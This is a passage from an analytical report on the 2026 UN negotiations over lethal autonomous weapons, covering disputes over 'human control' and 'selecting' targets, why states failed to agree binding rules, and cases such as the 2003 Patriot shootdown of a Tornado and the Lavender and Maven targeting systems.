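Israel said in the United Nations debate that the old pairing of terms invited people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. It preferred wording that allowed for judgment exercised through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that the judgment that implements the law must stay human. Greece accepted the new word order because it took the text to mean that humans exercise the control. Greece and the UK could thus support the same phrase with different ideas of what it required.

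Suppose software keeps a drone inside a boundary that an officer drew on a map. On the British view, the software is a control measure, and the officer supplies the human judgment by choosing the boundary. On the Greek view, a person has to exercise the control, perhaps by drawing the boundary or by watching the drone.

The draft under debate allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". The International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Canada also thought that control could be direct or indirect, and that people could exercise it before or during an attack. Bangladesh wanted a safeguard against human involvement that was merely remote or procedural.

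One proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that nobody could put this into practice, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for a person to think and intervene meaningfully. That argument is convincing for air defence but much less so for a munition that circles for six hours, where there is plenty of time and the obstacle is the lack of a radio link. A rule could have treated the two cases differently, but delegates were looking for one sentence to cover both.

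Just before the adoption, Türkiye put its interpretation on record, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It understood the references to control and human judgment as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring constant, direct control at every phase. It added that the paragraph on mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised. Self-protection might be a large exception if it included shooting back, which Türkiye did not specify.

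Delegates also disagreed about whether all the measures were required or states could choose among them. The ICRC holds that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or think they all had to be applied together, so a state could choose those that suit the circumstances. Russia said after the adoption that states should decide the forms and methods of human control.

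If states can choose freely from the list, it is hard to say which decisions, if any, it reserves for people. For example, a commander who sets a tight area but no time limit has followed Canada's approach but breached the ICRC's minimum. The flexible view still has some merit, because a ten-minute flight over open sea may not need every safeguard that a flight over a town would.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

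These rules apply only to weapons that fit the description in paragraph 25 of the adopted report. That paragraph covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to perform all three critical functions "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

Before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that, under this paragraph, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but did not adopt them. Such criteria would let a manufacturer take a weapon outside the rules by changing how it described the weapon.

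The US Navy has operated the Phalanx, a ship's gun, since 1980. It searches for threats, evaluates them, fires and checks the result without operator input, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Forces have used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft. Many aircraft have crews, so the Phalanx seems capable of killing in the required sense even if a ship only ever fires it at missiles.

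The reference to loss of life was a compromise. Some delegations wanted the definition to mention lethal force because the group's mandate concerned *lethal* weapons. Panama objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. Under the chair's understanding, the weapon must be capable of killing but need not kill each time it is used. A drone that destroys an empty lorry is covered if it could have killed a driver.

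The paragraph also distinguishes between targets chosen by people and targets chosen by the machine. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

For example, an officer studies a photograph of five tanks in an orchard and sends a munition to attack those five. People have determined the group, so the munition does not fit the description. If the officer instead sends it to attack any enemy tank in the valley, the munition fits the description, because the officer has named only a class and the munition selects which tanks to hit. The chair's own example of a specific group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified.

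Bangladesh raised its worry about this difference in the United Nations debate of 31 August. It preferred "group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might still let the weapon choose individuals within a broad category. The chair kept his word order but recorded an understanding that gives Bangladesh most of what it wanted.

Ireland was concerned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it ranges. Brazil proposed a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack, which several delegations supported, but the chair's recorded understanding of the phrase includes neither. Suppose the munition reaches the orchard four hours later, when the tanks have left and refugees have parked their tractors there. Ireland wanted the text to cover such a weapon. On the chair's explanation alone, the text probably wouldn't,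 because people chose the original formation. IHL would still apply to the attack.

No delegation objected when the chair read out his understandings, but a government could dispute them later because they are his statement and not part of the paragraph.

Many campaigners want, above all, for people to choose the specific target. The Geneva text uses that choice to define LAWS rather than reserving it for people. Under the exclusion, if a government keeps the choice with people, the weapon isn't a LAWS for that use. The government may also give the choice to the machine, provided it applies the measures.

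### How loose is the definition?

Sari calls the new wording, "operating together", a mixed success. Under the earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery was not part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that "operating together" means the same thing and avoids a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because components can operate together in a much looser arrangement.

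Modern forces often link many sensors and launchers in a network. One drone may detect a vehicle, a computer at headquarters may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. Ten minutes later, different equipment may do each job. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The word "capable" makes this harder because, read literally, it might cover any sensor that could contribute to an attack.

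Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. If a surveillance sensor counts as part of a weapon system because it may supply data to one, it might need such a review too. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended that.

Paragraph 25 describes a combination that can identify, select and engage, and a sensor alone can't engage anything, so the worry about single sensors may be a little overstated. The problem of the shifting network is harder to dismiss, because an army can't easily set limits on a weapon, or test it, if the weapon's components change during the battle.

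### What it means to select a target

The group spent two years on the verbs in the definition. According to the Lieber Institute article, it dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December without settling what identifying consists of. Selecting normally means choosing among alternatives by some criteria. With an autonomous weapon, people usually define the criteria and the machine finds an object that meets them. If "selection" includes both steps, people and machines share it, and the machine does all of it only if the definition leaves out the human contribution.

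"Identification" has the same ambiguity. The chair's 2025 background paper on the critical functions distinguished identification before activation from identification afterwards. After activation, it can mean finding new targets, matching an object against a stored profile, or recognising a target that people had already intended to hit. Two delegates who agree that a weapon "identifies" targets could therefore be thinking of quite different machines.

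Sari wanted states to drop the word "identify" and define selection broadly enough to include identification, because keeping the word could leave a loophole. Suppose an operator confirms that each dot on a screen is a vehicle, and the machine then decides which vehicles to destroy. A government could argue that a person identified the vehicles, so the system does not perform all three functions and is not a LAWS.

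The September text kept all three verbs, joined by "and", but it seems to narrow the loophole in another way, because the description now depends on what the machine can do. The clicks don't exclude a machine that could have identified the vehicles without them, though a machine that needs them might still fall outside the description.

Sari prefers to ask which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they delegate. This is a better question for people writing rules because the answer is a list of tasks, rather than the yes or no that comes out of the dispute over verbs. It also leads back to the legal assessment, the measure that most clearly refers to a human.

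### Must a person make the whole legal assessment?

The June 2026 draft still contained the words "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks they could mean either that a human must be responsible for the assessment but need not perform every part of it, or that machines may not perform any of it.

The ICRC takes the stricter position. It allows machines to do technical tasks, but holds that people cannot delegate the judgment of whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention once activated, people must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its mission, will be lawful. The ICRC proposes limits on targets, time and area to make this judgment realistic.

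Sari replies that part of the judgment can't be made when the weapon is activated, because there is only a category of target, such as enemy radars, and no particular object to verify. Proportionality can't be judged then either, since nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the target is and who is near it.

Technical tasks also cannot be neatly separated from legal ones. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, learns the visual features of a type of target before the strike and then compares them with its sensor data. Those features are a proxy for the legally relevant ones. When the bomb matches a shape to a target type, it carries out part of the verification that the law requires, whether or not this is called a legal determination.

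Sari also finds a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC regards an attack as starting at activation, and it says that attackers must keep gathering and evaluating information during the attack, as far as feasible. With a weapon that selects its own targets, only the machine can do this. If humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few lawyers accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and the states that drafted rules for using such weapons do not.

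This is a strong argument against the absolute version of the ICRC's claim, but the ICRC has a reasonable answer for narrow missions. If a weapon searches for ten minutes over open sea and the only vessels around are warships, an officer can judge every possible strike in advance, and the machine's confirmation adds little. In the final session, the ICRC asked delegates to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, rather than civilian objects that become targets through their use, such as a bridge. ICRC (2026) repeats this proposal and adds a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The two sides disagree less in practice as the limits get tighter, but when a weapon has six hours to search over a town, the machine's part of the assessment may determine who lives.

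Sari lists three ways to deal with the legal duties that remain after activation. In one, the weapon returns control to a person, along with the sensor information needed for a decision. Sari considers this self-defeating because it slows the attack. That objection seems too general, since a thirty-second human check would add little to a six-hour search, provided the radio link works.

The weapon can instead make the assessment itself. Current systems are widely thought to be unable to assess proportionality, because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military gain.

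The remaining way is to program the weapon to break off whenever an attack would raise a legal question it cannot handle. The weapon then doesn't have to weigh anything, but it would have to abandon many attacks, including those that threaten only civilian property. It must also be able to detect when such a question arises. The munition in the clinic example could not, because its sensor detects only radar signals and cannot detect a clinic.

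## Why did states fail to agree on a binding definition?

States agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate binding rules based on it. The most likely reason is that the United States and Russia wanted to stay free to develop and use such weapons, and the CCW's consensus rule let them block a much larger group of states. Disagreement over words such as "control" and "selection" made the September text vaguer, but it probably didn't decide the outcome in November.

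Why states failed to agree matters for an AI inspectorate. If the concepts were too hard to define, whoever drafts the rules for inspectors would probably have the same trouble, but if military interests were the obstacle, the concepts might still work for people who don't share those interests.

There are four main explanations, and more than one of them can be true:

- *Concepts:* delegations meant different things by the key terms.
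- *Interests:* some states did not want rules to cover weapons that they had or planned to build.
- *Law:* some governments hold that IHL is already enough, and that each state should choose its own forms of control.
- *Procedure:* any single party can block a decision.

### What the delegations wanted

Austria, which wanted a treaty, told a preparatory meeting in the week after the September session that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and that many national interpretations could undermine the law. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing.

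The ICRC also wanted a new protocol. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, went further. It told delegates on 31 August that the chair's draft would be a "bare minimum" even if states made it law, because it had no rule on weapons that target people, according to the United Nations transcript.

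Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI. It also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages, which it expected to reduce harm. It wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to continue as a forum for discussion.

The United States was more positive about the substance. It praised the new description as flexible and clear, and said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a mandate of several years, with subgroups of experts and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November it favoured voluntary, non-binding norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. The United States therefore seems to have wanted detailed guidance on existing law, but not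 new law.

China's position had changed considerably. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five features a weapon must have to count as a LAWS: enough payload to kill, no human intervention at any point in the task, no way to stop it once it has started, killing regardless of conditions and targets, and an ability to learn and extend its functions beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain them. The Harpy wouldn't qualify, since it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

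By August 2026 China was working from the chair's much broader draft. It warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too broad a scope would hold back technology. It wanted to leave out conventional weapons that international law already regulates and limit the definition to weapons designed to kill people. It also asked the chair to delete the sentence under which a weapon still counts if people have set its potential targets, because it might cover ordinary missiles.

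India also wanted a reference to lethal force, and worried that rules about "technological components" would hamper civilian research, since most of these components have peaceful uses. After the session it asked for more time to deliberate and reminded others that states "inhabit different security realities". Türkiye regarded the whole text as a non-binding technical reference. It objected wherever "should" had become "must", and said on the last day that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

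### The bargaining of September 2026

On 31 August the chair told delegates that they had the room for only thirty more hours. Russia called the draft a very good foundation and said that one more small step would bring agreement.

The United States and Russia then got most of what they had asked for that morning in the description of a LAWS. Both wanted it to mention killing, and the adopted paragraph does. The phrase "functionally integrated" was removed, as the United States wanted. Russia was willing to replace it as long as the description still covered weapons whose parts are in separate places, and the replacement, "operating together", seems to cover them. The chair also kept "specific group of targets", the word order that Russia preferred to the ICRC's. The United States lost on a smaller point, a phrase about the characteristics of targets.

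The states that didn't get the description they wanted were mostly others. Austria had argued that "lethal" is not a category in international humanitarian law, but accepted the word. China, India and Israel preferred a test based on what a weapon is designed to do, which the chair's recorded understanding rules out.

The rest of the text changed most on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. After the UN had switched off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. According to the summary, they removed:

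- the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- the requirement to take ethical considerations into account
- a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack

The changes came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to a summary of the same investigation by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not answer the newspaper's requests for comment.

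The public drafts support much of this account, because the references to predictability and reliability disappeared between 3 September and the adoption. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes but did not name them.

The Post's claim about human review of targets is harder to trace, because the December 2025 draft did not require a person to confirm each target. The Post may have meant the clause about a human assessing the legal obligations, or wording that appeared only in private talks.

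Like the two powers, Türkiye wanted softer wording. On 31 August it had asked the chair to restore the qualifier "adequately" to the paragraph on predictability and reliability.

The United States later said that the group had run out of time on some subjects. This is plausible for the review of modified weapons, which France also listed as unfinished, but a lack of time doesn't explain why delegates took out words already in the draft.

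At the last formal meeting, the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7:30 p.m. The session ended in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date of adoption is the 4th. The report recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

### How many states backed binding rules?

Published counts range from 42 to 163, because they measure different things:

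- In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.
- By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). After the September session, Human Rights Watch put it at 76, including 70 parties. That is a majority of the parties.
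- On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
- Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, as Jurist reported.

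The resolution put to the vote in October called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", but an instrument need not be binding. A government that wanted voluntary guidelines could have voted for it, so the number of votes in favour does not measure support for a binding instrument. The resolution was still stronger than UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 of the previous session, which asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

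The figure of 98 is the best available for binding rules, though it includes states that were merely open to the idea.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

When the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, states already had a proposal from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. He had suggested that they negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had earlier proposed a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

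A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day of the talks (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Diplomats had thought Russia was likely to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak (Løvold, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026).

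The most detailed account of the following days is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. It relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways. The table shows how the proposed mandate changed.

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
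| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
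| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock version, and both were removed. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

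The mandate that states adopted gives the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. According to Jurist, the GGE is to recommend one or the other. The parties will presumably decide on that recommendation by consensus too, so the objectors can use their veto again.

Reactions to the outcome of the talks were mixed. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

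Earlier mandates give the optimists some support. At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, states told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots called that mandate ambiguous and said it fell shockingly short. In 2023 the task became to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself. What the GGE is asked to produce has therefore become more definite over five years, although the verb "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate.

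The absence of the word "negotiate" from the new GGE mandate may also matter less than the newspapers suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and its work led to a treaty. But its mandate named a convention as the goal. The new GGE mandate names only "an instrument", which probably matters more than the missing verb.

### Did the concepts fail?

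Delegations read the key terms differently, as Greece and the United Kingdom did with "control and human judgement". Pakistan feared that the description's two sentences about choosing targets contradict each other. It argued that soldiers normally define a group of targets by its characteristics, so the exclusion for a "specific group" could cancel the rule that setting characteristics alone doesn't exclude a weapon.

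States agreed on a text despite their disputes over wording, which is a problem for this explanation. Those disputes also didn't match their positions on a treaty. Russia wanted the description to include weapons whose parts are scattered over several places, while Israel wanted only components that are integral to the weapon. These positions were nearly opposite, yet both states voted against the October resolution. The United States also voted no, although it and Russia had won most of the changes they wanted to the description. China, which failed to get its two main changes, wasn't among the five states that voted no.

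The reported events of the last night also count against it. Russia refused wording about what kind of process states would start, not wording about autonomy, selection or control. If the Russian delegation had no authority to accept negotiations, a better definition could not have helped.

Those who blame the concepts can reasonably reply that the September agreement was possible only because it left the hard terms open. Norway effectively said this on 31 August, when it called the unclear relation between the two sentences about targets "constructive ambiguity" for later work. The agreed paragraph also allows future changes, including the exclusion of whole types of weapon. Pakistan, which wanted a treaty, pointed out that the description neither prohibits nor permits anything and therefore need not be watertight.

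Governments can accept a description much more easily when it has no legal consequences. Suppose a treaty required a time limit for every autonomous weapon, and a government sent out a munition with no time limit to attack "the armoured column in the northern valley". If the column is a specific group of targets, the munition is not a LAWS and the government has done nothing wrong. If "the armoured column" means any tank in the valley, the government has broken the treaty. Under such a treaty, governments that were happy in September to leave vague what counts as a specific group of targets would have had to argue about it.

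This reply shows that a binding definition would have been hard to agree on, but it doesn't show that the difficulty caused the refusal, because most of the pro-treaty states planned to deal with it in negotiations. The African group told the September session that the remaining differences should not prevent states from moving forward, and Switzerland said that the final scope was a matter for negotiations. The objectors refused to let those negotiations begin, so we still don't know whether states could agree on what "select" or "control" means in a binding text.

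### Weapons that states want to keep

Several governments came fairly close to saying that they opposed a rule because they wanted to keep the weapons it would cover. Norway told the September session that some delegations wanted the description to exclude existing systems that have caused little controversy, such as ships' guns used against incoming missiles and some fire-and-forget munitions. China's remark about missiles fits this. Türkiye objected that one paragraph on mission changes might restrict systems that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. Many armed forces now care a great deal about this use.

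Creutz (2026) writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, that innovation, military advantage and great-power status appear to matter most. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Russia, like the United States, wants fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons. These are outside observers' judgments about motives, and neither government has described its position that way.

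The terms the objectors accepted are better evidence. In September they accepted a description that imposed no duties but was so broad that it probably covers the US Navy's Phalanx gun. A government worried mainly about a label would have fought that harder. The objectors reportedly removed language on predictability, reliability, prohibitions and restrictions, which could have led to duties, from the text and later from the mandate. This is what one would expect if they objected to limits on their weapons rather than to a description of them.

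Owning advanced weapons doesn't determine a government's position, however. France and Germany, which have large arms industries, joined 37 other parties in a statement that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. So did Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with many drones, called the draft a solid basis but asked for realistic scenarios and warned that any instrument would be effective only if states were ready to accept it.

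Perhaps governments disagreed because those that expect to have the best autonomous weapons lose more from limits than those that expect to face them. This guess would fit the United States and Pakistan, but it fits Belarus badly unless Belarus simply voted with Russia.

### Is existing law enough?

The legal argument against a treaty is that IHL applies to every weapon, so a commander who cannot use an autonomous weapon lawfully may not use it at all. On this view, a special treaty would be redundant, or harmful if it forbade a weapon that would hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. Armies also fight in very different conditions, as Singapore's air-defence example showed, which is a reason to let each state choose its own forms of control.

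Supporters of a treaty answer that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Two armies can apply the same rule on precautions to the same munition, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to obey the law. Austria made this point about national interpretations. The United States partly concedes it by asking for several more years of expert work on how the existing rules apply. Arguably, though, states still need only guidance on those rules, not new law.

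The instrument proposed on the Friday afternoon in November would mainly have specified and codified existing law, with further rules only "where appropriate". A government that objected only to *new* law could have accepted most of this. Russia still wouldn't negotiate, which suggests that the legal argument doesn't fully explain its position.

Even a treaty that only codified the rules of Additional Protocol I would give Türkiye, the United States, India and Israel obligations that they have so far declined, because they are not parties to the protocol. Russia is a party, so it can't object on this ground as easily.

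A binding text would also commit states to one interpretation of the law and let other governments accuse them of violating it. I think this connects the legal and military explanations, because a state that wants to choose its own forms of control may care less about the law's content than about keeping the right to interpret it.

### The veto

The consensus rule almost certainly changed the outcome. Seventy of the 128 parties had already said they supported negotiations, and in October opponents had lost the vote in the General Assembly by 163 to 5.

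The consensus rule also gives states leverage over procedure. In November 2024 the parties held their annual meeting in informal mode because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In August 2026 Russia again attached a condition. Its consent to the rules would lapse, and the group would have to reconsider them, if outside organisations politicised the work or accused states. Even a party that never blocks the final text can use such disputes to shorten the time for discussing it.

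The consensus rule explains how a small group could block agreement in November, but not why it wanted to. Under the same rule, which dates from the convention's early days, states adopted a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The group's most plausible reasons are military interests and, to a lesser extent, sincere legal conviction.

In 2025, when the 42 states made their statement, the group Article 36 considered it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument. It based this forecast on who was likely to object, before the description of a LAWS was finished, and the forecast turned out to be roughly right.

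The majority could also get around the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* points out that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines exists outside the CCW, whose own protocol only restricts them. Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to look elsewhere. Panama was already losing patience in September, when it proposed at most five days of meetings a year if the GGE got another mandate like the last one.

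Many other states wanted to keep the talks in the existing forum. South Africa, which supported a negotiating mandate, warned against moving them, and South Korea wanted all the major states involved. Their reason is strong, because a treaty written elsewhere could contain a precise and binding definition by 2028 but would not bind the United States or Russia if they declined to join.

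## Does human approval amount to control in practice?

Human approval often does not amount to control. In one well-documented accident, a missile crew authorised the shot but had almost no way of noticing that their machine was wrong. Newer software that proposes targets for people to approve has raised the same worry in Gaza and Iran, although the public evidence there is much weaker. An inspectorate would have a similar problem if its inspectors had to approve work done by AI agents.

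### Twenty-eight air defence systems

At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and some have automated parts of the job for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems from around the world and closely examines how people and machines worked together in four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Three of the four had shot down airliners (Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020). The fourth, the American Patriot system, had hit friendly military aircraft.

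Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it. This left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator might have little to do for hours except watch a screen, then have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out why a usually reliable machine has made a mistake, and act in time.

Bode and Watts call such control meaningless for two reasons. The operators can't really deliberate because the system is too fast and its tasks are too complex, and each small transfer of work to the machine has made a reduced human role seem more normal. They think armed forces have in this way set a low standard for human control without stating it, while diplomats in Geneva were still debating what the standard should be.

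The four detailed cases can't show how often human approval fails, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed. A crew that rightly holds its fire also leaves much less of a record. Bode and Watts favour a treaty, and they published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. But the Patriot case doesn't depend on their interpretation, because an official inquiry examined it.

### One minute in Kuwait

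On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery fired at the second one and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as the Harpy does, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, the battery had successfully engaged a real ballistic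 missile the day before.

Several things that the crew couldn't see on the display made the symbol unreliable:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq had. They were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its own crew didn't know.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
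- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of who was in the air.

The inquiry counted all of these as contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes and the crew's training. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The crew had followed its rules, and a separate American investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

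The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. A human crew launched the missile. In the terms of Article 36's 2013 paper, there was a positive human act and there were people who could answer for it, but the information was missing. The crew had very little reason to doubt the symbol, though they knew what it was supposed to mean and could have held their fire. That put them in a slightly different position from someone who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up.

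Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed.

An American task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance recommended "more operator involvement and control", as MIT Technology Review reported. It also observed that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The second point seems more important for the Tornado, because the operators were already involved and another control would not have told them that the aircraft was a returning British jet.

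### Software that proposes targets

The Patriot crew had to judge a single object that might have been about to kill them. Newer systems search large amounts of intelligence and propose many targets, which people then accept or reject.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* notes that Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender in this way for years. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published the best-known account of the human role, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, reviewers early in the Gaza war often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case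 in ten.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check either account. Both accounts include a human reviewer, but they differ on what that reviewer did.

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system. In 2024, the version used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result, all on one screen. In exercises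 in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a famously efficient cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still validate the models' labels. This plausibly describes the design, but the comparison with 2003 was about efficiency, so it is weak evidence of how carefully people checked the labels.

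US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. How much the software contributed is uncertain. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear how and to what extent the United States was using Maven in the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

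### A click counts as intervention

As these accounts describe them, neither Lavender nor Maven is clearly a LAWS, because the September description covers only systems that can act without an operator intervening. Maven may do most of the identifying and some of the selecting, but a person picks the target and orders the strike. A missile that then flies to a building someone has approved also falls outside the description, because people chose its specific target.

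The description sets no minimum for the intervention, so twenty seconds of human attention would keep a system outside it, as would one second on a literal reading.

The word "capable" could complicate this. If the software could send its own orders to the launcher, and the human click were only a setting that someone could switch off, critics could argue that the software and launcher together are able to act alone. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, found no indication that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the sequence altogether.

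These strikes are still subject to the law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, but not to the measures that delegates drafted for LAWS, such as limits on area and duration.

### The school in Minab

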